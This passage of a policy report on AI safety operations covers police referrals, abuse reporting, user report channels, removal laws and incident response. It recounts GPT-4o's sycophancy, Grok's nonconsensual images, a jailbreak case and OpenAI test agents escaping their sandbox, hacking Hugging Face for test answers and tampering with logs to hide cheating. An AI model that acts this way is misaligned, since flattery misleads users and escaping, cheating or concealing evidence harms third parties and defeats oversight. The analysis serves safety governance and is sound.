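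The delays are worrying because a report about a bomb due that afternoon is of little use the next day, and a man with a rifle could have acted over the weekend. An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended in the August case. The company did investigate and report the threat, but nearly four days is too slow for a system meant to prevent an attack.

In all five San Francisco cases that began in chats, Anthropic gave police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses. It did so even in the bomb threat case, where the analyst who reported the threat did not consider it credible. Anthropic was the target of that threat, so it was protecting its own staff when it decided whether to disclose the user's identity. An employer has good reason to be cautious, but it should be able to show that it would treat a similar threat against someone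 else's workplace the same way. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's policies cover what it may disclose but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold.

The statute in the Florida case covers written threats of a mass shooting, and the defence could argue that someone writing in what she thought of as a diary was not threatening anyone.

### Child abuse reports, which the law requires

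A US provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards reports to the police. According to Van Dort, the report must include the complete communication and identifying information about the person involved. Fines can reach $850,000 for the largest providers. The law does not require a provider to search for the material.

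OpenAI filed 126,597 child abuse reports from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. At that rate, it files roughly 300 for every referral about violence. Some of the difference comes from the legal duty to file these reports, and some from the kind of evidence. Software can check an uploaded image against a database of known ones, but it can't use that method to establish whether a user means a threat.

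The number of reports a service files is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place on it. Suppose users of two services each upload 1,000 illegal images. One service scans every upload, catches 90% of the images and files 900 reports. The other scans a tenth of its uploads with the same software and files 90. The second service looks ten times safer only because it scanned fewer uploads. Because the law requires companies to report but not to search, a company that searches thoroughly can get worse publicity than one that doesn't.

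Reports also don't correspond one to one with offenders or victims. One person can upload hundreds of files, and an old image can reappear on many accounts. OpenAI's 126,597 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, so some reports apparently had no separately counted content. To compare one year with the next, an outsider would need to know how many accounts were involved, how many files were new and what share of uploads the company scanned.

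### Parents and trusted contacts

Parents and friends can respond to a crisis without involving the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. OpenAI may notify them when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and the notice contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would also tell parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager for breaking its violence policies, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

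The violence notice partly makes up for a weakness of bans, since a parent who receives it can check whether there is a gun in the house. But these notices reach only families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager in serious trouble may be the least likely to agree to link them. The direct crisis line that Adam's Law allows in place of a parental notice may be more useful for that teenager.

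A parent may also be the wrong person to tell. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother first, and the alleged target in the Brazilian case was the user's child. Notifying a parent could also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. Before doing so, a reviewer should check whether the conversation describes violence at home and, if it does, contact a crisis service or the police instead.

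An adult user can name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support. Because the user chose this person, the notice intrudes less than a call to the police and is more likely to reach someone who can tell whether the user is joking. But the feature works only for people who set it up before they needed it, and NPR found it hard to find. OpenAI could offer it when a user creates an account, and occasionally ask whether the contact is still the right one.

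### The costs of false alarms

Tumbler Ridge shows how much harm a missed threat can cause. The harm from false alarms is more scattered and harder to count. Van Dort warns that officers arriving at someone's door can startle them and make a harmless situation dangerous. The risk is greater for a person in a mental health crisis. Police who receive many unfounded tips may take the next one less seriously.

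Users may also stop confiding in chatbots. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist and family, and someone in her position might say nothing if she expected a police visit. Such silence could also make planned violence harder to detect. Suppose 100 users a year reveal real plans for violence, and looser criteria raise the number the company refers from 40 to 60. If publicity about arrests leads a third of such users to keep quiet, only 67 reveal their plans and the company refers about 40 of them, the same number as before, while other users have become more guarded.

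Nobody has shown that the effect is that large, and some people keep typing threats even after reading about arrests. A company can limit the damage by explaining in plain language when a human may read a chat and when the company may call the police. It can reserve police referrals for danger to others or a suicide attempt already under way, and use helplines and trusted contacts for most suicidal users. That seems a better response to Tumbler Ridge than lowering the threshold for police referrals for every kind of risk.

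### Proposals for a duty to report

Van Dort finds no US law that requires providers to report credible threats. The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of customers' communications but allows it in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Canadian privacy law similarly permits disclosure without requiring it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, however, requires online platforms that suspect a serious threat to life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. Whether negligence law creates a duty to warn is a separate question.

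Canada's main proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The provision does not tell the company to hand over the conversation, though the Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that it would expose conversations to police review.

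The bill's sections on chatbots would require each operator to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications and the agencies it told. They would not require operators to call the police, and an operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The bill would still produce the breakdown by agency that OpenAI's total lacks, but the public version would have to leave out the circumstances of each notification.

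None of this is law yet. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). DLA Piper thinks the bill's provisions could take years to come into force even if it passes quickly.

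Van Dort wants lawmakers to go further and require providers to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the hardest judgement away from a company that worries about its reputation. It would also give companies a strong incentive to report every doubtful case, since they would be fined for failing to report a threat but not for raising a false alarm. If the invented service in the previous section forwarded every case its second check kept, the tipline would receive about 2,855 cases a day from that company alone, 2,000 of them harmless. A workable law would therefore need to require human review before a report and fund enough experts to read the reports.

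## Receiving and acting on reports from users and researchers

A company's monitoring covers only its own service, and only the harms it has decided to look for. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to turn a classmate's holiday photo into a fake nude and posts it on another site. The AI company's log may show only an image request that passed every filter. The classmate knows she never consented and can see where the picture has spread, but she may not have an account with the AI company. Unless the company accepts reports from people without accounts, it may never learn of the harm.

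### What each channel adds

| Channel | What it can reveal that monitoring misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | Bad replies that no classifier was built to detect | A dangerous reply looks the same as a dull one unless the user explains |
| In-app report | A reply the user found harmful, with its context | Users must recognise the harm themselves |
| Form for people who aren't users | Fake images, or a crisis that relatives have noticed offline | Staff must check claims from strangers |
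| Bug bounty | Jailbreaks and software faults that take skill to find | Pays only for the flaws listed in its rules |
| Flaw disclosure by researchers | Patterns across many chats or several companies' models | Researchers may fear a ban or a lawsuit |
| Protected employee channel | Unread queues and ignored warnings | Staff may fear retaliation |

A user whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed is unlikely to press thumbs-down, because the reply pleased them. Relatives may be the first to notice a change in the user, but they can't supply a link to a private chat. A form for relatives should accept the account's email address and a description of what they have seen. The company can then check the account without telling the relative what it contains or whether it exists. This secrecy matters because an abusive partner could use the same form to seek information about the user.

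Bug bounties overlap with flaw disclosure but usually cover fewer kinds of flaws. Anthropic's bounty paid for jailbreaks that got the model to answer questions about weapons, so a researcher who found the model encouraging an eating disorder would have needed another way to report it. A useful flaw report gives the model version, the steps that reproduce the fault and how often it occurs. If the flaw affects several companies' models, the researcher also needs a contact at each company and an agreed publication date. Companies can encourage reports by promising not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

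Employees can report problems that outsiders can't see, such as a queue that nobody has opened for a week. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. The law mainly covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A reviewer who wants to report that suicide flags are going unread would probably need a broader channel.

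### From a report to a fix

A reporting channel has to be easy to find. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to press thumbs-down under a message, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". That takes only a few taps, but a frightened user may not guess that the button for a poor answer is also the way to report danger. People can report a shared chat without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

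OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, which asks people who think something is illegal to explain why in detail and, where possible, to name the law. It warns that OpenAI may be unable to act without enough information. Victims shouldn't have to know the statute, so the form could ask what happened and leave the legal classification to staff.

Categories help sort reports, but they can confuse the people filing them. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) traced the steps for reporting intimate images on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Most made users pick a single category, although a fake nude often comes with threats or a home address. Snapchat asked people to report both in the app and on a web form. A better system would accept several categories and send the report to the right team whichever form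 the person used.

Reviewers usually need the conversation to judge a report, so the reporting form should attach it with the user's consent. Mistral AI tells users that reporting content gives the company the right to access their input and the output to improve its services, worldwide and for as long as intellectual property rights last. That is a broad permission to ask of someone reporting a reply about their own suicide attempt. Separate consent boxes for investigating the report and improving the product would let the person agree only to the investigation.

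The company should acknowledge the report at once with a reference number, then sort it by severity. A threat to someone's life might need a person's attention within the hour, while a complaint about an old reply could wait a week. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that child abuse reports use structured fields, mark priority clearly and bundle related files, and the same practices would help here. Whoever reads the reports also needs a way to call incident staff at night. OpenAI's help page says that its Model Quality team may review reported content and apply filters. That process suits a report about an unreliable website, but a report that a user is about to hurt someone should not end with a quality team.

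Each report also needs a deadline and an answer. Harlan and colleagues found that none of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline or a channel for follow-up questions. X, which hosts the chatbot Grok, promised notification after "a few days". OpenAI says on its form that reporters should receive an acknowledgement and that it will notify the content's owner if it acts, but it doesn't promise to tell reporters the outcome. Silence can also add to the workload by prompting repeat reports. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who reported intimate image abuse got no response and 41% reported the content more than three times to get one.

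The response to a report should explain the decision and how to appeal it. Both the reporter and the person whose content or account is affected need the right to appeal.

An AI service often needs to do more than close each report. A website can deal with a reported picture by removing that copy, but a chatbot that gave one user a starvation diet can give it to the next user too. If 40 people report such replies, staff should group the reports, put someone in charge of fixing the fault and add examples to the test set. After changing the prompt, filter or model, they should rerun the test and inform the people who reported the problem.

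### What happened when researchers filed reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles reports in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT-5 about suicide and self-harm in one chat and eating disorders in another. They then reported each of the 20 most harmful replies separately through OpenAI's web form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered one report within two weeks. The answer came on the seventh day and didn't identify which report it concerned or offer a next step.

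This was a small test. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI's system may have treated them as duplicates. The lack of a reply also doesn't prove that nobody read them, but the girl in the scenario would have had no way of knowing whether anyone had read her report. OpenAI could easily repeat the test itself, with different accounts and more kinds of harm.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a better controlled test that a University of Michigan team ran on X before the US removal law described below took effect. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people and reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

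Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Qiwei Li, the lead author, attributes it to legal pressure, because copyright law backed only one set of reports. X may also have built a better system for copyright claims, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, X removed such images in about a day, so it would struggle to argue that prompt removal was technically infeasible.

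### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, whether real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A valid request contains a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent, and contact details. The reporting form should collect all of these at once, because the image may otherwise stay up while staff ask for a missing signature.

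The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, can seek $53,088 per violation. In its business guide, the FTC tells platforms to give each request an identifying number and to tell the requester whether the content was removed and, if not, why. It also advises them to make it easy for people without accounts to submit requests, and suggests using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing.

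Exact copies are only part of the problem, because an abuser can make a new image from the same photo in seconds. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images that Grok made on X, therefore calls for ways to detect repeated targeting of the same person. The company that runs the image tool can do more than a site that only hosts the result, because it can block further editing of the source photo and restrict the account that keeps uploading it.

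The Act's coverage of AI companies is less clear. It applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and to those that regularly publish or host intimate images shared without consent. Harlan and colleagues say the definition leaves unclear what duties companies that only make image tools have. The FTC has nevertheless warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photos, that they appear to be violating the Act because they have no removal process. According to the FTC's template for these letters, they are not a formal determination. A chatbot that shows images only to the user who requested them may fall outside the Act, but a company whose chatbot has a public gallery would be unwise to assume the same.

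Most large platforms had at least a reporting form ready in time. Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms between May 12 and May 19 and found a way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. The check didn't show whether the platforms acted on reports. People whose images stay up past the deadline can complain to the FTC through a dedicated site, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

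The FTC's public enforcement so far appears to consist of warnings. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). As the title suggests, the suits are about how Grok came to produce the images, which a removal deadline does not address.

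### Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all kinds of illegal content but sets no fixed deadline for acting on reports. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report such content. They must acknowledge each report, decide on it in a timely way, and tell the reporter the decision and how to challenge it. Shared ChatGPT links and custom GPTs fit these rules fairly well, because users share them with others. A private ChatGPT reply fits less well, because the model wrote it and it may be harmful without being illegal. CCDH's unanswered reports may therefore not have breached Article 16.

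The European Commission has since placed ChatGPT under the DSA's most demanding rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI must now assess systemic risks every year. Services in this tier also undergo independent audits. KPMG found that the duty to tell people who file reports the outcome and their options for redress drew the most negative opinions in the 2024/2025 audits. On this duty, 43% of audit reports found against the platform, even though these platforms are run by very large companies with years of experience.

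### False reports

A short deadline can encourage companies to remove too much. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, warned that the Take It Down Act has no safeguards against false complaints, according to Harlan and colleagues. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the incentive is to "just remove it". She worried that people would use the law against trans people, sex workers and political speech.

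Harlan and colleagues still favour removing a reported intimate image first and checking afterwards, with a strong right of appeal. This is reasonable when the person reporting says they are the one shown, because an hour online can do lasting damage, while a wrongly removed image can be restored. It is a poor rule for closing accounts or custom GPTs, because a hundred near-identical complaints may come from one organised group. Staff should treat such complaints as a single allegation until someone has checked it.

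Companies can review reports first when they come from people or groups with a good record. The DSA gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national regulators approve. One of them, France's Point de Contact, sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025, and Better Internet for Kids reports that they led to 28,800 removals, or 97%. Platforms may check this source's reports less closely, so the figure isn't a pure measure of accuracy. A company should audit a sample of reports even from its best sources.

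### Measuring whether the channel works

Median time to action is a common measure, but it can hide long delays. If software closes 60% of reports within minutes and the rest wait ten days for human review, the median is a few minutes. Companies should also publish how long the slowest tenth of reports take and what share miss their deadline, broken down by severity.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median time for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting by the number of reports. Suppose a category has three subcategories: 900 reports with a median of 200 hours, 10 with a median of two hours and five with a median of one hour. OpenAI's method gives two hours, although the typical reporter waited about 200. A published median of "0 hours" can mean anything up to half an hour.

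The letter also says that OpenAI counts notices under the category the reporter chose, even if reviewers later find a different violation. The counts therefore reflect what people complained about more than what OpenAI found. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to remove content or provide information under the DSA in 2025, so that year's report doesn't show how quickly the company would comply with one.

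The share of appeals that succeed gives some idea of how good the first decisions are. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the DSA. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the overall error rate. If a company makes 1,000 decisions, 20 people appeal and six win, it has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but only 0.6% of the total, and nobody has rechecked the other 980. A very low share may mean that appeal reviewers are approving whatever the first reviewer decided.

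People may also struggle to find the right place to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes over social media decisions, received nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025, but only about 3,300 were within its scope. A company can check for the same problem by counting the reports that staff have to transfer between teams.

None of these measures covers reports that are lost before anyone records them. To find those, a company can do what the Michigan and CCDH researchers did and file test reports through every channel, including some at weekends and some from people without accounts. The staff who handle them should not know which reports are tests. The company can then count how many were acknowledged, how many reached the right team and how many were answered. For reports of a real fault, it can also check whether the chatbot still gives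 the same reply a month later.

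## Responding to a safety incident

A company can handle most bad replies through its ordinary reporting process, but some problems do too much damage while staff work through a queue. If a new model starts endorsing users' delusions, or an image tool starts making fake nude images of strangers, every hour of investigation exposes more people to harm. An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or a safeguard fails at scale. During an incident, somebody has to decide whether to switch off something people are using, even though the evidence is incomplete.

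### From the first signal to the review

The usual procedure is to detect the problem, rate its severity, name a lead, contain the harm, preserve evidence, find the cause, fix it, notify the people affected and review the response. These steps overlap. For example, a team may have to save a log before containing the harm, and warn a victim before finding the cause.

The first sign of a safety incident can come from a classifier, a user's report, a journalist or another company, and it may not look like a safety incident. One sign of the Hugging Face incident described below was an ordinary server outage. Whoever is on call should give the problem a provisional severity rating within minutes and use it to decide whom to wake. The rating should be based on how badly people could be hurt, how many are exposed and whether the harm is continuing.

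It also helps to decide in advance how sure the company must be before it acts. As with filter thresholds, this depends on how bad each mistake would be, but here the losses grow by the hour. If containment would stop the harm, it is worth doing when the probability that the signal is real exceeds C / H, where C is the hourly loss from containment and H is the hourly harm from a real problem.

Suppose switching off an image editor costs $20,000 an hour, and suspected abuse would do $1 million of harm an hour if it were real. The company should switch the editor off if there is more than a 2% chance that the abuse is real. This threshold doesn't depend on how long the investigation takes, so needing another day to be sure is no reason to leave the editor running.

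The incident lead needs the authority to switch off a feature without first calling the company's managers together. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Someone outside the team whose product is down should approve the restart, because that team is under the most pressure to resume.

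Evidence of an incident is easy to lose, and a screenshot often isn't enough to reproduce a fault because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Before changing anything, the team should save the conversation, the model version, the system prompt, the classifier scores and the thresholds in force, and suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs. If this would delay containment, the team can copy the settings first and collect the rest afterwards.

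Once the harm has stopped, engineers can look for the cause and test a fix on the original case, on reworded versions and on harmless requests that resemble it. The company should first notify the people who can still protect themselves, including deployers that use the same model and users who have already received a dangerous reply. A later review should establish who had an earlier warning and why it was not passed on.

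### Containing a model's behaviour

When ordinary software has a bug, engineers can usually reproduce it, restore the previous version and confirm that the bug is gone. A model's fault is often a tendency that shows up in some replies and not others, so engineers can't confirm a fix from one good reply. The previous version may also have a milder form of the same fault. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't recall their copies.

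| Measure | Typical speed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model may follow the new instruction imperfectly |
| Tighten a classifier's threshold | Minutes | More harmless requests blocked; no help with harms the classifier can't recognise |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Legitimate users lose it too, and another app may still offer it |
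| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Other users can copy the method |
| Roll back the model | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Faults that the newer version fixed come back |
| Stop an agent and revoke its access | Minutes to days | Accounts or passwords it left behind may still work |

Companies usually need a quick, partial measure to contain the problem while they prepare a slower one. Containing agents can resemble evicting an intruder. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. A company that keeps a current list of where each model version runs can avoid that kind of search.

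### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. It first acted to contain the problem about three days after the release began, and fully contained it after about five.

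Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It also suspected that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy, because users often reward agreement.

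Afterwards, OpenAI said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if no metric supported them. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for some users. Its response after launch was fairly quick, and the prompt change was a sensible stopgap. However, the rollback restored a model that was less sycophantic but still did worse on sycophancy than ChatGPT-5 in the later tests described above.

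### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X introduced a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by its parent company, xAI. Within days, people were using Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in images posted as public replies. By January 2, 2026, French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors, and Grok's account had posted a reply acknowledging lapses in its safeguards. The chatbot generated that reply, so it was not safe to treat it as a statement by the company.

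On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's public replies. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The announcement came about two weeks after the complaints became widespread, and reporters could still get such images from the separate Grok app.

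CCDH estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8, or roughly 270,000 a day. The group extrapolated from a sample and could not establish how many of the images showed real people without their consent. Even if only a small share did, each day of delay affected many people. The subscriber limit was poor containment because it reduced the volume but left the tool available to any abuser willing to pay. X could have switched off edits to photos of people for everyone while it built a better filter, with little disruption to legitimate users.

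xAI also had months of warning. In August 2025, the "spicy" setting in Grok's video tool had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity, and consumer groups had called for an investigation. A company that had seen this should have tested the editing button for the same abuse before releasing it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The agents were not part of a deployed service, but the incident provides the most detailed public record of how a large AI company handled early warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's technical report and Hugging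 Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| Saturday, June 27 | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| Sunday, July 5 | After an outage, responders find an internal server compromised, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
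| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Sunday, July 19 | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment |
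| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The break-in began two weeks after the June 27 alert and more than six weeks after the sightings in late May. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

The July 5 response repaired the system but left the danger in place. Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known weakness and told the software's maker about it. But they restarted the tests two days later without addressing the models' tendency to look for ways out, and the agents were back online within about a day. The leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models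 resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend. The classification affects the investigation, since a security team will look for the weakness in the system and an alignment team will ask why the model was looking for one.

Accounts differ on who discovered the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that its security team had found the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face published its post. The technical report largely reconciles these accounts. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI, but staff didn't connect it to the Hugging Face incident until July 20.

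Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort security alerts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Any company that may need AI to investigate an attack should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

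OpenAI has since required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in the investigation after learning what to look for. The company also found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had those protections but had not applied them to the tests.

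The most useful change is a rule for severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. Under this rule, the responders who confirmed on June 27 that agents were misusing an internal server would have had to stop the test. The rule will also interrupt some harmless work. OpenAI evidently values caution highly, since it paused some training after the incident and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

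The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and the break-in began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has changed its own alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An incident plan that works only during office hours would have been little help to either company.

Outsiders have examined the models more closely than OpenAI's decisions. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate its safeguards or how well it responded to the incident. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the warning in May. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could cover some of what the review did not.

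### Which incidents companies must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
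| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, for most systems until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but it puts into practice a legal duty that has applied since August 2025 |

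California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California and will send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

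The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
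- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition is much broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Grok's images caused no bodily injury that SB 53 would cover, but they arguably count as a serious incident in the EU. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which contains the reporting deadlines.

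A California official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI disclosed in its August 26 technical report that the models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to conceal cheating, which strengthens the argument that they deceived their developer. Whether the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a harder question, but OpenAI's description of it as a "warning shot" about loss of control would help anyone arguing that it did.

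A reporting duty would not have sped up OpenAI's first public disclosure, because the company published it a day after making the connection. The duty could have made a difference in May or June if the law had covered agents that escape their restrictions without hurting anyone. Arnold and Llerena favour such a wider trigger, based on whether an event reveals something new about a model's risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for a stronger law.

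Outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed in California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. California will begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, and New York will do so in 2028. At the August hearing, the chair of the privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The reports need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

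Public incident databases are useful for finding earlier examples of a harm, which can help a company design tests or help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. Editors of the AI Incident Database review submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI incidents monitor collects news reports automatically. These databases are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because they depend on what becomes public. A faulty update that reaches hundreds of millions of people may also count as one incident, just like a single injury.

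### A jailbreak and an injury on a Friday evening

In an invented case, a hospital doctor in California uses a chatbot company's web form to report an injury at 7 p.m. on Friday, December 11, 2026. A 20-year-old has badly burned his hands while following the chatbot's instructions for a homemade firework. He got past the chatbot's safeguards with a jailbreak from an online forum. The company makes its own frontier model, has over $500 million in annual revenue and has signed the EU code.

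The on-call reviewer tries the jailbreak on a test account and finds that it still works. The lead blocks the exact text, which takes minutes, and lowers the threshold of the explosives classifier to catch reworded versions. By 8 p.m. the team has also saved the conversation and the settings in force, and stopped the logs from expiring. US courts generally expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so saving these records is probably the team's most urgent legal duty that evening.

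The company searches its logs and finds 60 other accounts that used the same jailbreak that week. It should warn the users who received the firework instructions that following them could cause serious injury. If any conversation suggests a planned attack, a reviewer has to decide that night whether to call the police. The company should also tell deployers of the model that evening, because their filters may not catch the jailbreak. It should warn other developers too, since the same text may work on their models.

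The duties to notify regulators are much narrower:

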